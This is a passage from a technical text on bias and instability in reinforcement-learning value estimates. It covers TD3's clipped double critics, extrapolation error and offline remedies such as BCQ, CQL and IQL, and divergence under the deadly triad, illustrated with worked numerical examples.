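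The earlier remedies worked less well in actor-critic methods. The Double DQN approach made little difference because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks nearly agree. Training two actors, each with its own critic, and using each critic to compute the other's targets worked better. Some overestimation remained because both critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other.

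Their algorithm, TD3, uses one actor and two critics. The actor's target copy proposes the next action, with a little noise added, and both target critics evaluate it. The smaller of the two values goes into a single target,

r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)),

and both critics train towards it.

Taking the minimum of two critics can make the bias negative, for the same reason that taking a maximum makes it positive. If both critics are unbiased at the chosen action and have independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the smaller value is too low by 0.56σ on average. With fresh noise at every backup and a discount of 0.99, the error would settle at about −56σ. In practice the actor also prefers overrated actions, which raises the estimates, so the sign of the bias depends on which effect is larger. On the two walking robots, Fujimoto and colleagues found that taking the minimum greatly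 reduced the overestimation. They acknowledge that it may cause underestimation, but consider that far preferable because the actor avoids underrated actions, so their errors spread less.

That helps the agent learn, but an estimate that is too low is still a wrong forecast. Taking the minimum also penalises uncertainty. If two states are both worth 5 and the critics' noise is 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second, the smaller estimate averages 4.72 in the first and 3.87 in the second. Fujimoto and colleagues see this as an advantage because it steers the agent towards states with reliable estimates. But someone comparing the two estimates would wrongly conclude that the second state is worse.

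The benefit of using the lower of two value estimates depends on the task. Without this step, TD3's average return on Ant, a four-legged robot, fell from 4,185 to 850. On HalfCheetah, the return rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793.

### Many actions

Overestimation and underestimation can both become severe when there are many actions. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, tested nine existing and new methods on a task with a single state and 20 to 80 actions. Every action returns to the same state with a random reward of mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so every true value is 0. The discount is 0.95. These are the highest estimated values at the end of training, averaged over 1,000 runs:

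| Method | 20 actions | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 24.6 | 32.8 | 36.7 | 39.6 |
| Maxmin Q-learning | 4.5 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| Double Q-learning | −27.4 | −40.2 | −48.9 | −53.5 |
| Ensemble Bootstrapped Q-learning | −27.6 | −40.0 | −48.7 | −53.5 |

Maxmin Q-learning takes the smaller of two estimates for each action, then picks the highest of these. Ensemble Bootstrapped Q-learning extends double Q-learning to more than two estimators. It was the only other existing method with a negative bias, and the remaining four overestimated. The biases per backup are modest, but the accumulated error at this discount is 19 times as large, so an estimate of 24.6 corresponds to a bias of about 1.3 per backup.

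The negative errors for double Q-learning are puzzling, because van Hasselt's result predicts no bias when the actions are equally good and the two tables are unbiased and independent. Li, Tan and colleagues attribute the errors to a gap between the tables that widens as actions are added, but a gap that is equally likely to go in either direction would average out. The errors could also come from how the agent gathers data. It mostly repeats actions that look good, so an action with unlucky early rewards is rarely tried again and keeps its low estimate, while estimates that start too high get corrected. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

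Their remedy uses one table to shortlist the K highest-valued actions, then takes the other table's highest value among them. With K = 1 this is double Q-learning, and with every action on the shortlist it overestimates as Q-learning does. For 40 actions, K = 4 gave −2.4 and K = 5 gave +3.9. The best K was 3 for 20 actions and 6 for 80, so K has to be tuned for each task against known values or measured returns.

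### Recognising the bias in a trained agent

The first evidence of this mechanism is a positive error. With exploration off, a critic trained with a plain maximum should overestimate the returns of its own greedy policy, even on states from the training data. We can tell without test runs that an estimate above the largest possible return, such as 12 in the corridor, is too high, but not why. A negative error doesn't rule out the mechanism if the agent trained with double or clipped targets, because those may have overcorrected.

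The bias should also grow with the number of actions that are close in value. A tester can estimate each action's return by repeated runs, as in the earlier tests, and compare the overestimation in states with many near-equal actions to that in states with one clear best action. If retraining is practical, a stronger test is to add duplicate actions, such as several buttons that all move right. Duplicates leave the true values unchanged, so if the estimates rise, taking the maximum is a likely cause.

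The most direct test is to retrain with a second estimator evaluating the selected actions. If the gap between estimates and returns shrinks, the maximum probably caused at least part of it. The second estimator has to be used during training, because applying it only to the finished critic removes the last step of selection but leaves the bias passed on by earlier targets. The two versions should also have the same number of updates per network, because fewer updates could by themselves slow the accumulation of errors. Nagarajan and colleagues checked this by doubling the update rate of their method, and its overestimation was still lower than Double DQN's.

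If the gap doesn't shrink, the two estimators may share their errors, possibly because both networks extrapolate in the same way for actions absent from the data.

### When the ranking survives

As in the earlier corridor example, adding the same amount to every Q-value does not change how the actions rank, so a uniform overestimate does not affect the agent's decisions. Pong comes close to this case, and DQN slightly overestimated its returns there but still played optimally.

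Overestimation is rarely uniform, however, because noise and the number of near-equal actions differ between states. Döring and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two groups of actions. Suppose every action on the left has a mean reward of 0.5 and little noise, while ten actions on the right have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. After 25 tries each, the averages on the right have a standard error of 2, so the highest of them is about 2.6 on average. Q-learning then prefers the right, even though those actions lose on average. In the roulette example, the bias was almost identical across all 170 bets, so it barely changed their ranking. The harm was that it made betting look better than leaving the table, the one action whose value wasn't overestimated.

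For the same reason, a tester can't always correct a reading by subtracting the average bias. An average measured within five cells of the coin would be too small for cells farther away, where the error has passed through more backups.

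## Values of actions missing from the data

Overestimation from taking the highest estimate is worse when that estimate is for an action missing from the training data, because no experience limits how wrong it can be. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) use the term extrapolation error for the error that enters value learning when a target uses a state-action pair that is absent or rare in the data.

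Extrapolation error matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of past behaviour and can't try out actions until training ends. Researchers want to use these methods in robotics and healthcare, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. The goal is usually to learn a better policy than the one that produced the data, so the agent has to estimate the values of actions that rarely or never appear in it.

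### One backup through an unseen action

Suppose every agent in a record of the corridor walked right. The network has learned the correct value of stepping right from the cell at four steps, 7.29. The record contains no step to the left from that cell. The true value of that step is 5.90, but the network happens to return 9.5. The Q-learning target for stepping right from the cell at five steps is then

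0 + 0.9 × max(7.29, 9.5) = 8.55,

where the correct target is 6.56. Stepping right from that cell appears in the record many times, and its value is now 2 too high. If the record also covers the cell at six steps, the target there becomes 7.70 instead of 5.90.

Further training on the same record doesn't remove the error, because no recorded step supplies a target for Q(4, left). In a table, the entry stays at 9.5. In a network, updates to the shared weights may change the estimate, but nothing moves it towards 5.90 in particular. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning on a fixed record converges to the correct values of a different environment, in which every unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to that action's initial table entry. Here the agent learns the correct values for a corridor where stepping left at four steps from the coin ends the episode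 with a reward of 9.5.

Four steps from the coin, the agent moves left, because its estimate is 9.5 for left and 7.29 for right. At five steps it moves right, provided the estimate for left there is below 8.55. It moves back and forth between the two cells and earns nothing, although its estimates for these moves are 9.5 and 8.55. If the network had returned 2 for Q(4, left), the maximum would have been 7.29 and the agent would have walked to the coin. Overestimates of unseen actions therefore cause the harm in Q-learning, although extrapolation can just as easily produce underestimates.

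An agent that keeps learning while it acts can correct the same mistake in four steps. With a step size of 1, it moves left from the cell four steps from the coin, finds no prize, and lowers Q(4, left) to 0.9 × 8.55 = 7.70. It moves right again and lowers Q(5, right) to 6.93. On its second step left, Q(4, left) falls to 6.23, below the 7.29 for moving right. The next step right restores Q(5, right) to 6.56, and the agent walks on to the coin. The agent corrected the overestimate because it kept trying the overvalued action. It tends to avoid undervalued actions, so correcting an underestimate takes deliberate exploration.

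Actor-critic agents have the same difficulty, because the actor moves towards actions that the critic overrates. In *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021) split the gap between the learned policy and the best policy into several terms, one of which is the sum of the backup errors along the learned policy's own path. Overestimates on that path make the gap larger, and a policy that maximises the estimates tends to choose paths that contain them. They add that poorly covered states have the same effect as unseen actions, and so do recorded actions with few examples, which may look good only through luck.

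Fujimoto and colleagues also separate absent data from two related causes of error. The first is that the data can misrepresent a random environment. If a trapdoor catches the agent one time in three and the data contain three crossings, there is about a 30% chance that all three were safe, and the critic then learns the values of a corridor without a trapdoor. The second is that training gives little weight to state-action pairs that are rare in the data, even ones that the new policy would use constantly.

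They also give a small example in which the value estimates are correct for every recorded action but the policy is still bad. There are two states and two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first state, and all other rewards are 0. The data contain one step of the best policy from each state, so each action appears once. The learning method estimates an action's value in a new state from recorded examples of the same action in other states. With a discount of 0.9, it estimates the value of the rewarded action as 5.26 and the other as 4.74 in both states. Both estimates are correct in the state where the action was recorded. But the agent also picks the rewarded action in the second state, where it gives no reward, and never returns to the first state to collect the reward again.

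### Two learners with the same data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained new agents with DDPG on data that those agents had no part in gathering, under three conditions:

- **Final buffer.** A DDPG agent trained for 1 million steps with large random noise (0.5) added to its actions, to give the data variety. The new agent then learned from everything the first had stored.
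- **Concurrent.** Two agents trained side by side for 1 million steps, and only one of them acted, with noise of 0.1. Both learned from the same stored experience.
- **Imitation.** A trained agent acted as an expert and recorded 1 million steps, from which the new agent learned.

Each condition used five random seeds. To check the learned values, the experimenters sampled 100 state-action pairs from the stored data, ran the current policy from each to the end of the episode, and computed the discounted returns.

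In all three conditions the new agent did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data. The concurrent condition is the most informative, because the two agents used the same algorithm on the same data and still performed very differently in every trial. Only the data-gathering agent's value estimate was stable. In the final-buffer condition the new agent's estimates were highly unstable despite the variety in the data. With expert data they diverged rapidly and the agent failed to learn. An expert almost always takes the right action, so the data contain almost no evidence about the value of other actions.

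Data that cover more states and actions can be more useful for learning than data from a better policy. In two much smaller tasks, a pendulum and a two-joint arm, DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 steps of random actions. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to the small state and action spaces, which random behaviour can cover.

### A passive copy of a successful agent

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the concurrent condition into a general method. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movement developed normal vision. In their version, an active and a passive Double DQN agent start with different random weights and train on identical batches in the same order, but only the active agent's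 actions produce data.

The passive agent generally learned poorly across 57 Atari games. Its value estimates were similar to the active agent's for actions the active agent usually took, but less close for other actions. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

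Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping, which spreads errors from unseen actions to familiar ones, amplifies the passive network's failure without causing it. They trained the passive network on targets computed entirely from the active agent's networks. This eliminated the overestimation relative to the active agent, but most of the performance gap remained in all but the easiest games.

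In a stricter experiment, the passive agent started as a copy of a normally trained agent. The original was then frozen and went on generating data, on which the copy trained. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, although it began as a good player with the same policy that generated its data. It also collapsed when it learned to predict Monte Carlo returns, with no bootstrapping or maximum in its training targets. In that case its prediction error on the data fell as it should, but its estimates were wrong for actions that the frozen policy rarely took. Because the copy chose whichever action had the highest estimated value, it soon took some of those actions.

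Given this result, a tester who compared the copy's estimates with measured returns on states and actions from its training data would find them accurate, but the agent's choices depend on estimates for actions missing from that data. The test therefore has to cover the values of the actions the agent would choose in those states.

Other variations support the same explanation. The passive agent did better relative to the active one when the active agent explored more. Having the game randomly repeat actions made little difference, since this doesn't add new choices to the data. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. Training it to copy the active network's values for every action, including those not taken, greatly narrowed the performance gap and closed it in some games. The passive agent also improved substantially when 10–20% of its data came from its own play, and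 the gap disappeared when half did.

The network also affects how well an agent learns from fixed data. In one experiment, the two agents shared all layers except the last, which the passive agent trained separately, and the passive agent played as well as the active one. Ostrovski and colleagues take this as a hint that flexible networks extrapolate wrongly where a fixed dataset has gaps. They conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. This goes beyond what their experiments can show, because they mostly used one family of algorithms without the remedies designed for offline learning.

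### Staying close to recorded actions

The most direct remedy is to keep the policy from choosing actions unlike those in the data. For a table, Fujimoto and colleagues restrict the maximum in the Q-learning target to recorded actions:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over those a′ for which (s′, a′) is in the data.

In the corridor, the target for the cell at five steps goes back to 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56 because left is no longer a candidate. In a deterministic environment, with a record made of complete trajectories, this rule provably finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. That policy does at least as well as the recorded one from any recorded state.

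In a continuous environment almost no action occurs twice, so their algorithm, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), replaces "recorded" with "similar to recorded". A generative model G learns to propose actions that resemble those in the data. For each state BCQ draws n proposals, adjusts each by a learned amount ξ of at most Φ, and takes the one with the highest value:

π(s) = argmax Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)), with a₁, …, aₙ drawn from G(s).

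The method is imitation with one proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches Q-learning with unlimited proposals and adjustments. The published version uses ten proposals and trains two critics. The target mixes their values, with weight 0.75 on the smaller and 0.25 on the larger.

BCQ matched or beat the policy that gathered the data in every condition, and its value estimates stayed stable. In the imitation condition, simply copying the expert did better than BCQ. When the experimenters loosened the restriction by allowing larger adjustments on expert data, performance dropped and the values became less stable. However, a later comparison, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), found that when a single policy had produced the data, even algorithms designed for fixed data failed to outperform that policy.

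A BCQ estimate predicts the return from acting as well as possible while staying close to the recorded actions. If every recorded agent took a long route, the estimate reflects that route, so a low value doesn't mean that the state is bad. Mixing two critics also biases the estimate. If the critics are unbiased and have independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the estimate for any given action is 0.28σ too low on average, but picking the best of ten proposed actions raises it again.

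### Pushing unseen actions down

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changes the critic instead of the policy. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

α (E[Q(s, a)] for a from π − E[Q(s, a)] for a from β) + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − target)²].

Here π is the policy being learned, β is the policy that generated the data, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the values of actions that π favours and raises the values of actions common in the data. Both averages use states from the data. A widely used version replaces the first average with a soft maximum over all actions, log Σ exp Q(s, a), which pushes the highest values down most strongly.

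For a table, setting the derivative to zero shows what the penalty does to each number:

Q(s, a) = target − α (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1).

Suppose that four steps from the coin, the recorded agents went right 80% of the time and left 20%, the new policy goes each way half the time, and α is 1. The estimated value of going left is then 1.5 below its target, and the estimated value of going right is 0.375 above its target. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the estimate is 0.56 too low. If the new policy went left 95% of the time, the average would be 3.5 too low.

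Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, CQL's estimate of the policy's value in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. This guarantee covers only the average over the policy's actions. Individual Q-values can still be too high, particularly for common actions, because CQL includes a term that raises the values of recorded actions. A simpler version without that term keeps every Q-value at or below its true value but lowers the estimates further.

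The shortfall builds up through bootstrapping, as overestimation does. If the average were 0.56 too low at every step of a task that never ends, the total shortfall at γ = 0.9 would be 5.6. The size of the shortfall depends on how far the policy has moved from the recorded one. Leaving out approximation error, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) equates the gap with the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of the distance between the two policies. It also shows that CQL's performance falls on two robot tasks as the share of random data rises. With a large share of random data, a good policy is very different from most of the record, so the penalty falls heavily on good behaviour.

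A CQL estimate can be slightly or far below the true value, so an estimate of 4 could mean a true value of 4.5 or 9. Two states with equal true values can get different estimates because the policy's actions differ more from the data in one of them. The estimate is still useful for cautious decisions. If it is above a safety threshold, the true value probably is too, but a low estimate alone isn't evidence of danger.

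The guarantee has two gaps that matter in unfamiliar situations. First, the proof assumes that every action has some probability in the recorded data. If the record contains no step to the left, β is 0 for that action, the squared error does not constrain its value, and nothing limits how far the penalty pushes that value down. The result depends on how strongly and for how long training applied the penalty. Second, the guarantee covers only states in the record. Kumar and colleagues note that training never queries values in other states, although the policy may reach such states later. A CQL critic trained on five cells of the corridor can still overestimate values at twenty.

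Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) limits how far CQL's penalty can push. It targets agents that first learn from a record and then continue learning by acting. Suppose CQL has lowered the value of stepping right at four steps from 7.29 to 4. The agent then tries left, observes a return of 5.9, and switches to left, although right is better. Cal-QL replaces Q(s, a) in the push-down term with

max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s)),

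where V_ref(s) is the value of a reference policy, usually the one that made the record, estimated from recorded returns. If the recorded agents averaged 6.2 from that cell, the penalty stops acting once the estimate for right reaches 6.2, and one return of 5.9 doesn't displace it. "Calibrated" here means only that the policy's estimated value is not below that of the reference policy. The estimate aims to lie between the reference value and the true value of the learned policy, which is narrower than CQL's range but doesn't make predictions match average outcomes.

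Other methods set the penalty by uncertainty. Deng and colleagues train several critics and subtract a multiple of their standard deviation from each target, so estimates fall most where the critics disagree. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the reward in the target alone and change the next action. They compute a cautious value,

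½(Q₁ + Q₂) − β × ½|Q₁ − Q₂|,

with β now a setting for the strength of caution, and move the policy's proposed action a short distance in the direction that raises this value most. With their setting of β = 1, the formula is simply the smaller of the two critics, the same quantity that TD3 puts in its target. The new part is that this quantity also decides which action the target evaluates. They report improvements when they add the method to two existing offline algorithms. Early in training, though, the critic estimates the value of a slightly different policy from the one the agent will use, and the difference disappears only as the size of the shift declines to zero. If both critics overrate the same unseen action, the method also has no reason to avoid it.

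### Never asking about unseen actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) removes the troublesome query. It trains a separate state value V, and the Q-target uses V(s′) instead of the value of some chosen next action:

minimise E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²] and E[ℓ(Q(s, a) − V(s))],

with both averages over recorded actions only. The function ℓ(x) is τx² when x is positive and (1 − τ)x² when x is negative. With τ = 0.5 the two sides count equally, and V is the average value of the recorded actions. With τ near 1, recorded actions that are better than V pull harder than worse ones, so V moves towards the value of the best recorded action.

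Suppose the recorded agents at four steps went left half the time and right half the time, and the Q-values are correct at 5.90 for left and 7.29 for right. With τ = 0.9, V is 7.15, close to the value of going right. If only one recorded step in ten went right, V drops to 6.60, although the best available action is the same. An IQL value therefore lies somewhere between the average and the best Q-value among the recorded actions, depending on τ and on how often the good actions occur. It only approximates the value of the final policy, and shortfalls at later states also lower it through the targets.

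IQL prevents errors at unseen actions from spreading, but it doesn't correct them. If the record has no step to the left, the Q-network still returns some number for left, perhaps the same 9.5 as before. No target uses that number during value learning, but no recorded step to the left supports it either. Anyone who reads it afterwards may be misled, and it may also affect the agent's behavior, depending on how the agent obtains a policy from the values.

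### Whether values are the main obstacle

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, dispute the usual explanation that offline agents perform poorly because their value functions are poor. They studied algorithms that learn values first and then derive a policy, and varied the amount of data for each stage separately. The value methods included IQL and SARSA. SARSA uses the recorded next action in its targets, so it estimates the value of the policy that generated the data.

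They compared three ways to get a policy from the values. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates recorded actions, giving exponentially more weight to those whose Q exceeds V. DDPG+BC trains the policy to raise Q directly and adds a term that keeps it close to recorded actions. SfBC samples actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest Q, much as BCQ does. These are some of their scores, averaged over data amounts and eight seeds:

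| Task | Value method | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah (exploratory data) | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Cheetah (exploratory data) | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Ant in a large maze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Ant in a large maze | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hopper | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |

On Cheetah, switching from AWR to DDPG+BC raised the score by 30 points with IQL and 53 with SARSA, while changing the value method under AWR raised it by only 7. DDPG+BC did at least as well as AWR in 15 of 16 settings. In the maze, though, the value method determined the outcome, since SARSA scored 0 however the policy was extracted. The scores support the claim that policy extraction often, but not always, matters more than the value method.

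DDPG+BC's success is a little surprising given the experiments on extrapolation error, because it evaluates Q at the policy's own actions, which may be absent from the data. But its closeness term keeps those actions near recorded ones, and since value learning has already finished, a bad estimate can make the policy worse but can't feed back into the values. The two bodies of work therefore conflict less than they seem to, because Fujimoto, Ostrovski and their colleagues mostly show what happens without safeguards against unseen actions, while Park and colleagues study what limits agents that have them.

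They also report that offline agents often act nearly optimally in states like those in the data, but lose most of their performance in new states that they reach when they run. Data with wider coverage helped, even if the recorded behaviour was worse. Using the value function to adjust the policy during the run, in the states the agent met, also helped. If that adjustment helps, the critic must often rank actions usefully in states outside its data, even if its estimates there are inaccurate.

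## Value estimates that grow without limit

When an agent learned from a fixed record of the corridor, its wrong value of 9.5 for an unseen step raised other estimates but did not change. In a network, the wrong value can grow too. States share weights, so raising one estimate can also raise the estimate used to compute its target, which makes the error larger at the next update. The values can then grow without limit, even in a task with no choice of actions, where there is no maximum over actions to cause overestimation.

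### Two states and one weight

The smallest example has two states, A and B, and a critic with a single weight w. The critic's estimate is w for A and 2w for B. A leads to B, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0 and w = 0 would be exactly right. Suppose training updates only A. Its TD target is 0 + γ × 2w, so with step size η the update is

w ← w + η(2γw − w) = w[1 + η(2γ − 1)].

If γ is above ½, the factor in brackets is greater than 1, so w moves away from 0 whether it is positive or negative.

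Hanna, who uses this example in his lectures, starts with w = 10, a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1. The estimate for A is 10 and its target is 19.8, so the update raises w to 10.98. This raises the estimate for B from 20 to 21.96 and A's next target to 21.74, so the gap between A's estimate and its target grows from 9.8 to 10.76. Each update multiplies w by 1.098, and 100 updates multiply it by about 11,500. The critic's estimate for A is then about 115,000, although the environment contains no reward.

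The example combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three stops the growth in this example.

Training is on-policy only if it updates B as often as the agent visits it. Suppose B leads back to itself nine times out of ten and otherwise ends the episode. The one visit to A multiplies w by 1.098, each step from B to itself multiplies w by 0.996, and the last step, whose target is 0, multiplies w by 0.6. Every episode therefore shrinks w by at least a third. If training updates A and B equally often, B still gets fewer updates than it would on-policy, and w grows on average for any discount above about 0.89.

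Without bootstrapping, the target for A is the actual return, 0, and each update multiplies w by 0.9. Bootstrapping later also makes w shrink here. With a ten-step target, the critic adds up ten rewards before using an estimate. By then, 61% of runs from A have ended, so the average target is 0.70w, which is less than the current estimate.

Without function approximation, the two values are stored separately in a table. If they start at 10 and 20 and training updates only A, A's value rises to 19.8 and stops. That estimate is still wrong, but it can't grow further, and updating B as well would bring both values to 0.

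A small change to the function can keep the estimates from growing without limit. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues gave the critic one more learnable number, u, so that its estimates became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). With A and B updated equally often, the values first seemed to diverge, then recovered and converged to 0.

### Baird's counterexample

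Value estimates can also grow without limit when the critic has several weights and training updates every state, unlike in the two-state example. Baird (1995) showed this in *Residual Algorithms*. The usual textbook version of his example has seven states and two actions. One action leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the first six at random. Every reward is 0 and the discount is 0.99. The critic is linear, with eight weights, and estimates the value of state i as 2wᵢ + w₈ for the first six states and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh. Setting all the weights to 0 therefore gives the correct values.

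The policy under evaluation always goes to the seventh state. The agent that gathers the data goes there one time in seven, so the data contain all seven states equally often. Suppose every weight starts at 1 except w₇, which starts at 10. The estimates are then 3 for each of the first six states and 12 for the seventh, and the target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The updates for the six low estimates all raise w₈, while the update for the seventh, which is only 0.12 above its target, barely lowers it. After one sweep over all seven states with a step size of 0.01, the seventh state's estimate is 13.06 and the others are 3.89. The gap between the six estimates and their new target has grown from 8.88 to 9.04, and with repeated sweeps the weights diverge.

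This calculation uses exact averages, so more data would not help. Importance sampling would not help either, because it corrects which action enters the target but not how often each state gets an update.

### What on-policy learning guarantees

A table of value estimates can't diverge in this way because a full Bellman update of every entry shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. This property is called contraction, and Chen and Maguluri (2026) build their analysis of Q-learning on it in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*.

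A critic with shared weights also has to fit the new targets, and fitting can undo the improvement. In the two-state example with w = 10, the largest error is 20. The Bellman update gives targets of 19.8 for A and, on average, 17.82 for B, so the largest error falls slightly. No single weight matches both targets, and the best compromise, counting A and B equally, is w = 11.09, which puts B's value and the largest error at 22.2. Fitting a linear critic never increases the average squared distance between two sets of values, a guarantee that Kang (2026) uses in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. However, this guarantee concerns an average and the Bellman guarantee concerns the largest error, so together they do not ensure that the error shrinks.

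Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD learning converges with probability 1 when the data is on-policy. It converges because the Bellman update shrinks the average distance between the estimates and the true values when states are weighted by how often the policy visits them. Their shorter conference paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, lists the conditions: the process must keep returning to every state, no feature may be redundant, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate.

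The theorem also bounds the average error of the result. For one-step TD learning, the bound is 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the best possible weights, which is a factor of 100 at a discount of 0.99. TD(λ), which blends in longer returns, lowers this factor to 10.9 at λ = 0.9 and to 1 at λ = 1, where the targets are full returns. But the average weights states by how often the policy visits them, so even a convergent critic can be badly wrong in a rare state.

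Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also show that, for any sampling distribution that differs from the policy's own, they can construct an environment in which a linear critic diverges. A mismatch doesn't cause divergence in every task, and Hanna suggests that learning may be fine when the policy that collects the data is close to the one being evaluated. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also construct a smooth nonlinear critic that diverges even on-policy. They describe it as somewhat contrived and leave open whether ordinary neural networks could diverge in the same way. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a later proof that on-policy TD learning converges to the global solution for one class of very wide networks.

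Convergence is also harder to guarantee when the policy changes along with the values. Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights of a linear SARSA agent can't diverge but may keep oscillating within a bounded region. Two copies of such an agent saved at different points in training could therefore give different value estimates for the same state, and the difference wouldn't be a sign of divergence.

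### How often values left the possible range in Atari games

DQN combines all three parts of the triad and still learned to play many Atari games. To find out when the combination causes trouble, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 games, three times each, for a total of about 57,000 runs. They varied four things:

- the target, which could use the main network or the target network to select the next action, and either one to evaluate it;
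- the number of steps before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10);
- the size of the network, in four steps;
- how strongly training favoured transitions with large errors when it sampled from stored experience, with or without a correction for the uneven sampling. This is prioritised replay, and stronger prioritisation makes the data more off-policy.

They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so every true value lies between −100 and 100. They defined soft divergence as any action value outside that range, and detected it by recording the largest absolute action value throughout training. Other researchers use "divergence" more loosely. For example, *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) applies it to unrealistically high values that ruin the agent's choice of actions.

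No run grew without limit, in the sense that no value ever overflowed the computer's number format. Soft divergence was common, though. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning targets, which use the main network for both jobs. When the target network selected the action and the main network evaluated it, the rate was 33%. For Double DQN, which does the reverse, it was about 10%. Both changes reduce overestimation, so the difference between 33% and 10% suggests that evaluating with a separate network helps in its own right. Other changes also made a large difference:

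| Change | Update rule | Soft divergence before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1-step to 10-step targets | Q-learning | 94% | 21% |
| From small to larger networks | Q-learning | 53% | 67% |
| From even to strongly prioritised sampling | Q-learning | 52% | 77% |
| From even to strongly prioritised sampling | Double DQN | 2% | 23% |

The result for network size surprised the experimenters, who had expected larger networks to behave more like tables. Larger networks nevertheless achieved higher scores.

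Many runs had values above a million early in training, but these typically fell back below 100, much as in the two-state example with the extra parameter. Each run lasted only about 20 million frames, so the results don't cover instability that appears later.

Agents whose values stayed within the range tended to play better. This is a correlation, and some of the changes could have improved scores for other reasons. Ten-step targets, for example, also pass information about rewards back faster. Some Q-learning runs had values around 1,000 and still scored reasonably well, which the experimenters attribute to a roughly correct ranking of actions. The best-scoring variant used plain Q-learning targets with ten steps, a large network and uniform sampling.

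### Target networks, truncation and normalisation

A target network helps because updating the critic no longer moves the target immediately. In the two-state example, suppose training copies w into a target network every 100 updates. Between copies, the target for A stays at 1.98 times the copied w, and w settles there. So every 100 updates multiply w by 1.98, compared with about 11,500 without the target network. But after ten copies, w has grown to 926 times its starting value. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues also point out that a target network slows the divergence in this example but does not prevent it.

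Proofs about target networks therefore need extra conditions. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* (2025) treats three methods as one family, distinguished by how many updates they make towards each fixed target. TD learning makes one, a method with a target network makes several, and fitted Q-iteration makes, in effect, infinitely many. The paper derives exact conditions for each to converge, but only for evaluating a fixed policy with a linear critic. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) studies the harder case in which the policy depends on the learned values. Of the earlier proofs it reviews, one covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy, another allows nonlinear critics but requires the problem to be sufficiently smooth and well behaved, and a third needs further assumptions and a linear critic with more weights than necessary.

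*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives a different check for stability. In Q-learning, the highest-valued action changes as the weights change, so the update switches between several matrices. The check uses their joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of switches can produce. If it is below 1, the averaged, noise-free version of learning is stable. The two-state example has no choice of action, so its only matrix is the number 1.098, which fails the check.

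Truncation caps the estimates in the target at the largest possible return. The *Switching System* paper lists a convergence result for target networks combined with truncation. Capping stops the growth, but it doesn't make the values right. If the cap in the two-state example is 100, A's target can never exceed 99, and w climbs to 99 and stays there, even though the true value is 0.

Layer normalisation rescales the signals in a layer of the network so that their overall size is fixed. If we rescaled the features of A and B to the same size, both estimates would be w, and each update would multiply w by 0.999. The critic could then no longer tell A from B, but a wide layer can still distinguish states by the pattern of its signals. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) proves that normalisation limits the instability that comes from off-policy data and from the network's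 nonlinearity. The nonlinear part shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as the layer's width k grows. Part of the off-policy instability remains in the weights of the final layer, so the analysis also uses regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Normalising just before the final layer also keeps the critic's estimates for unfamiliar inputs within a limit set by the final weights, though those estimates can still be wrong.

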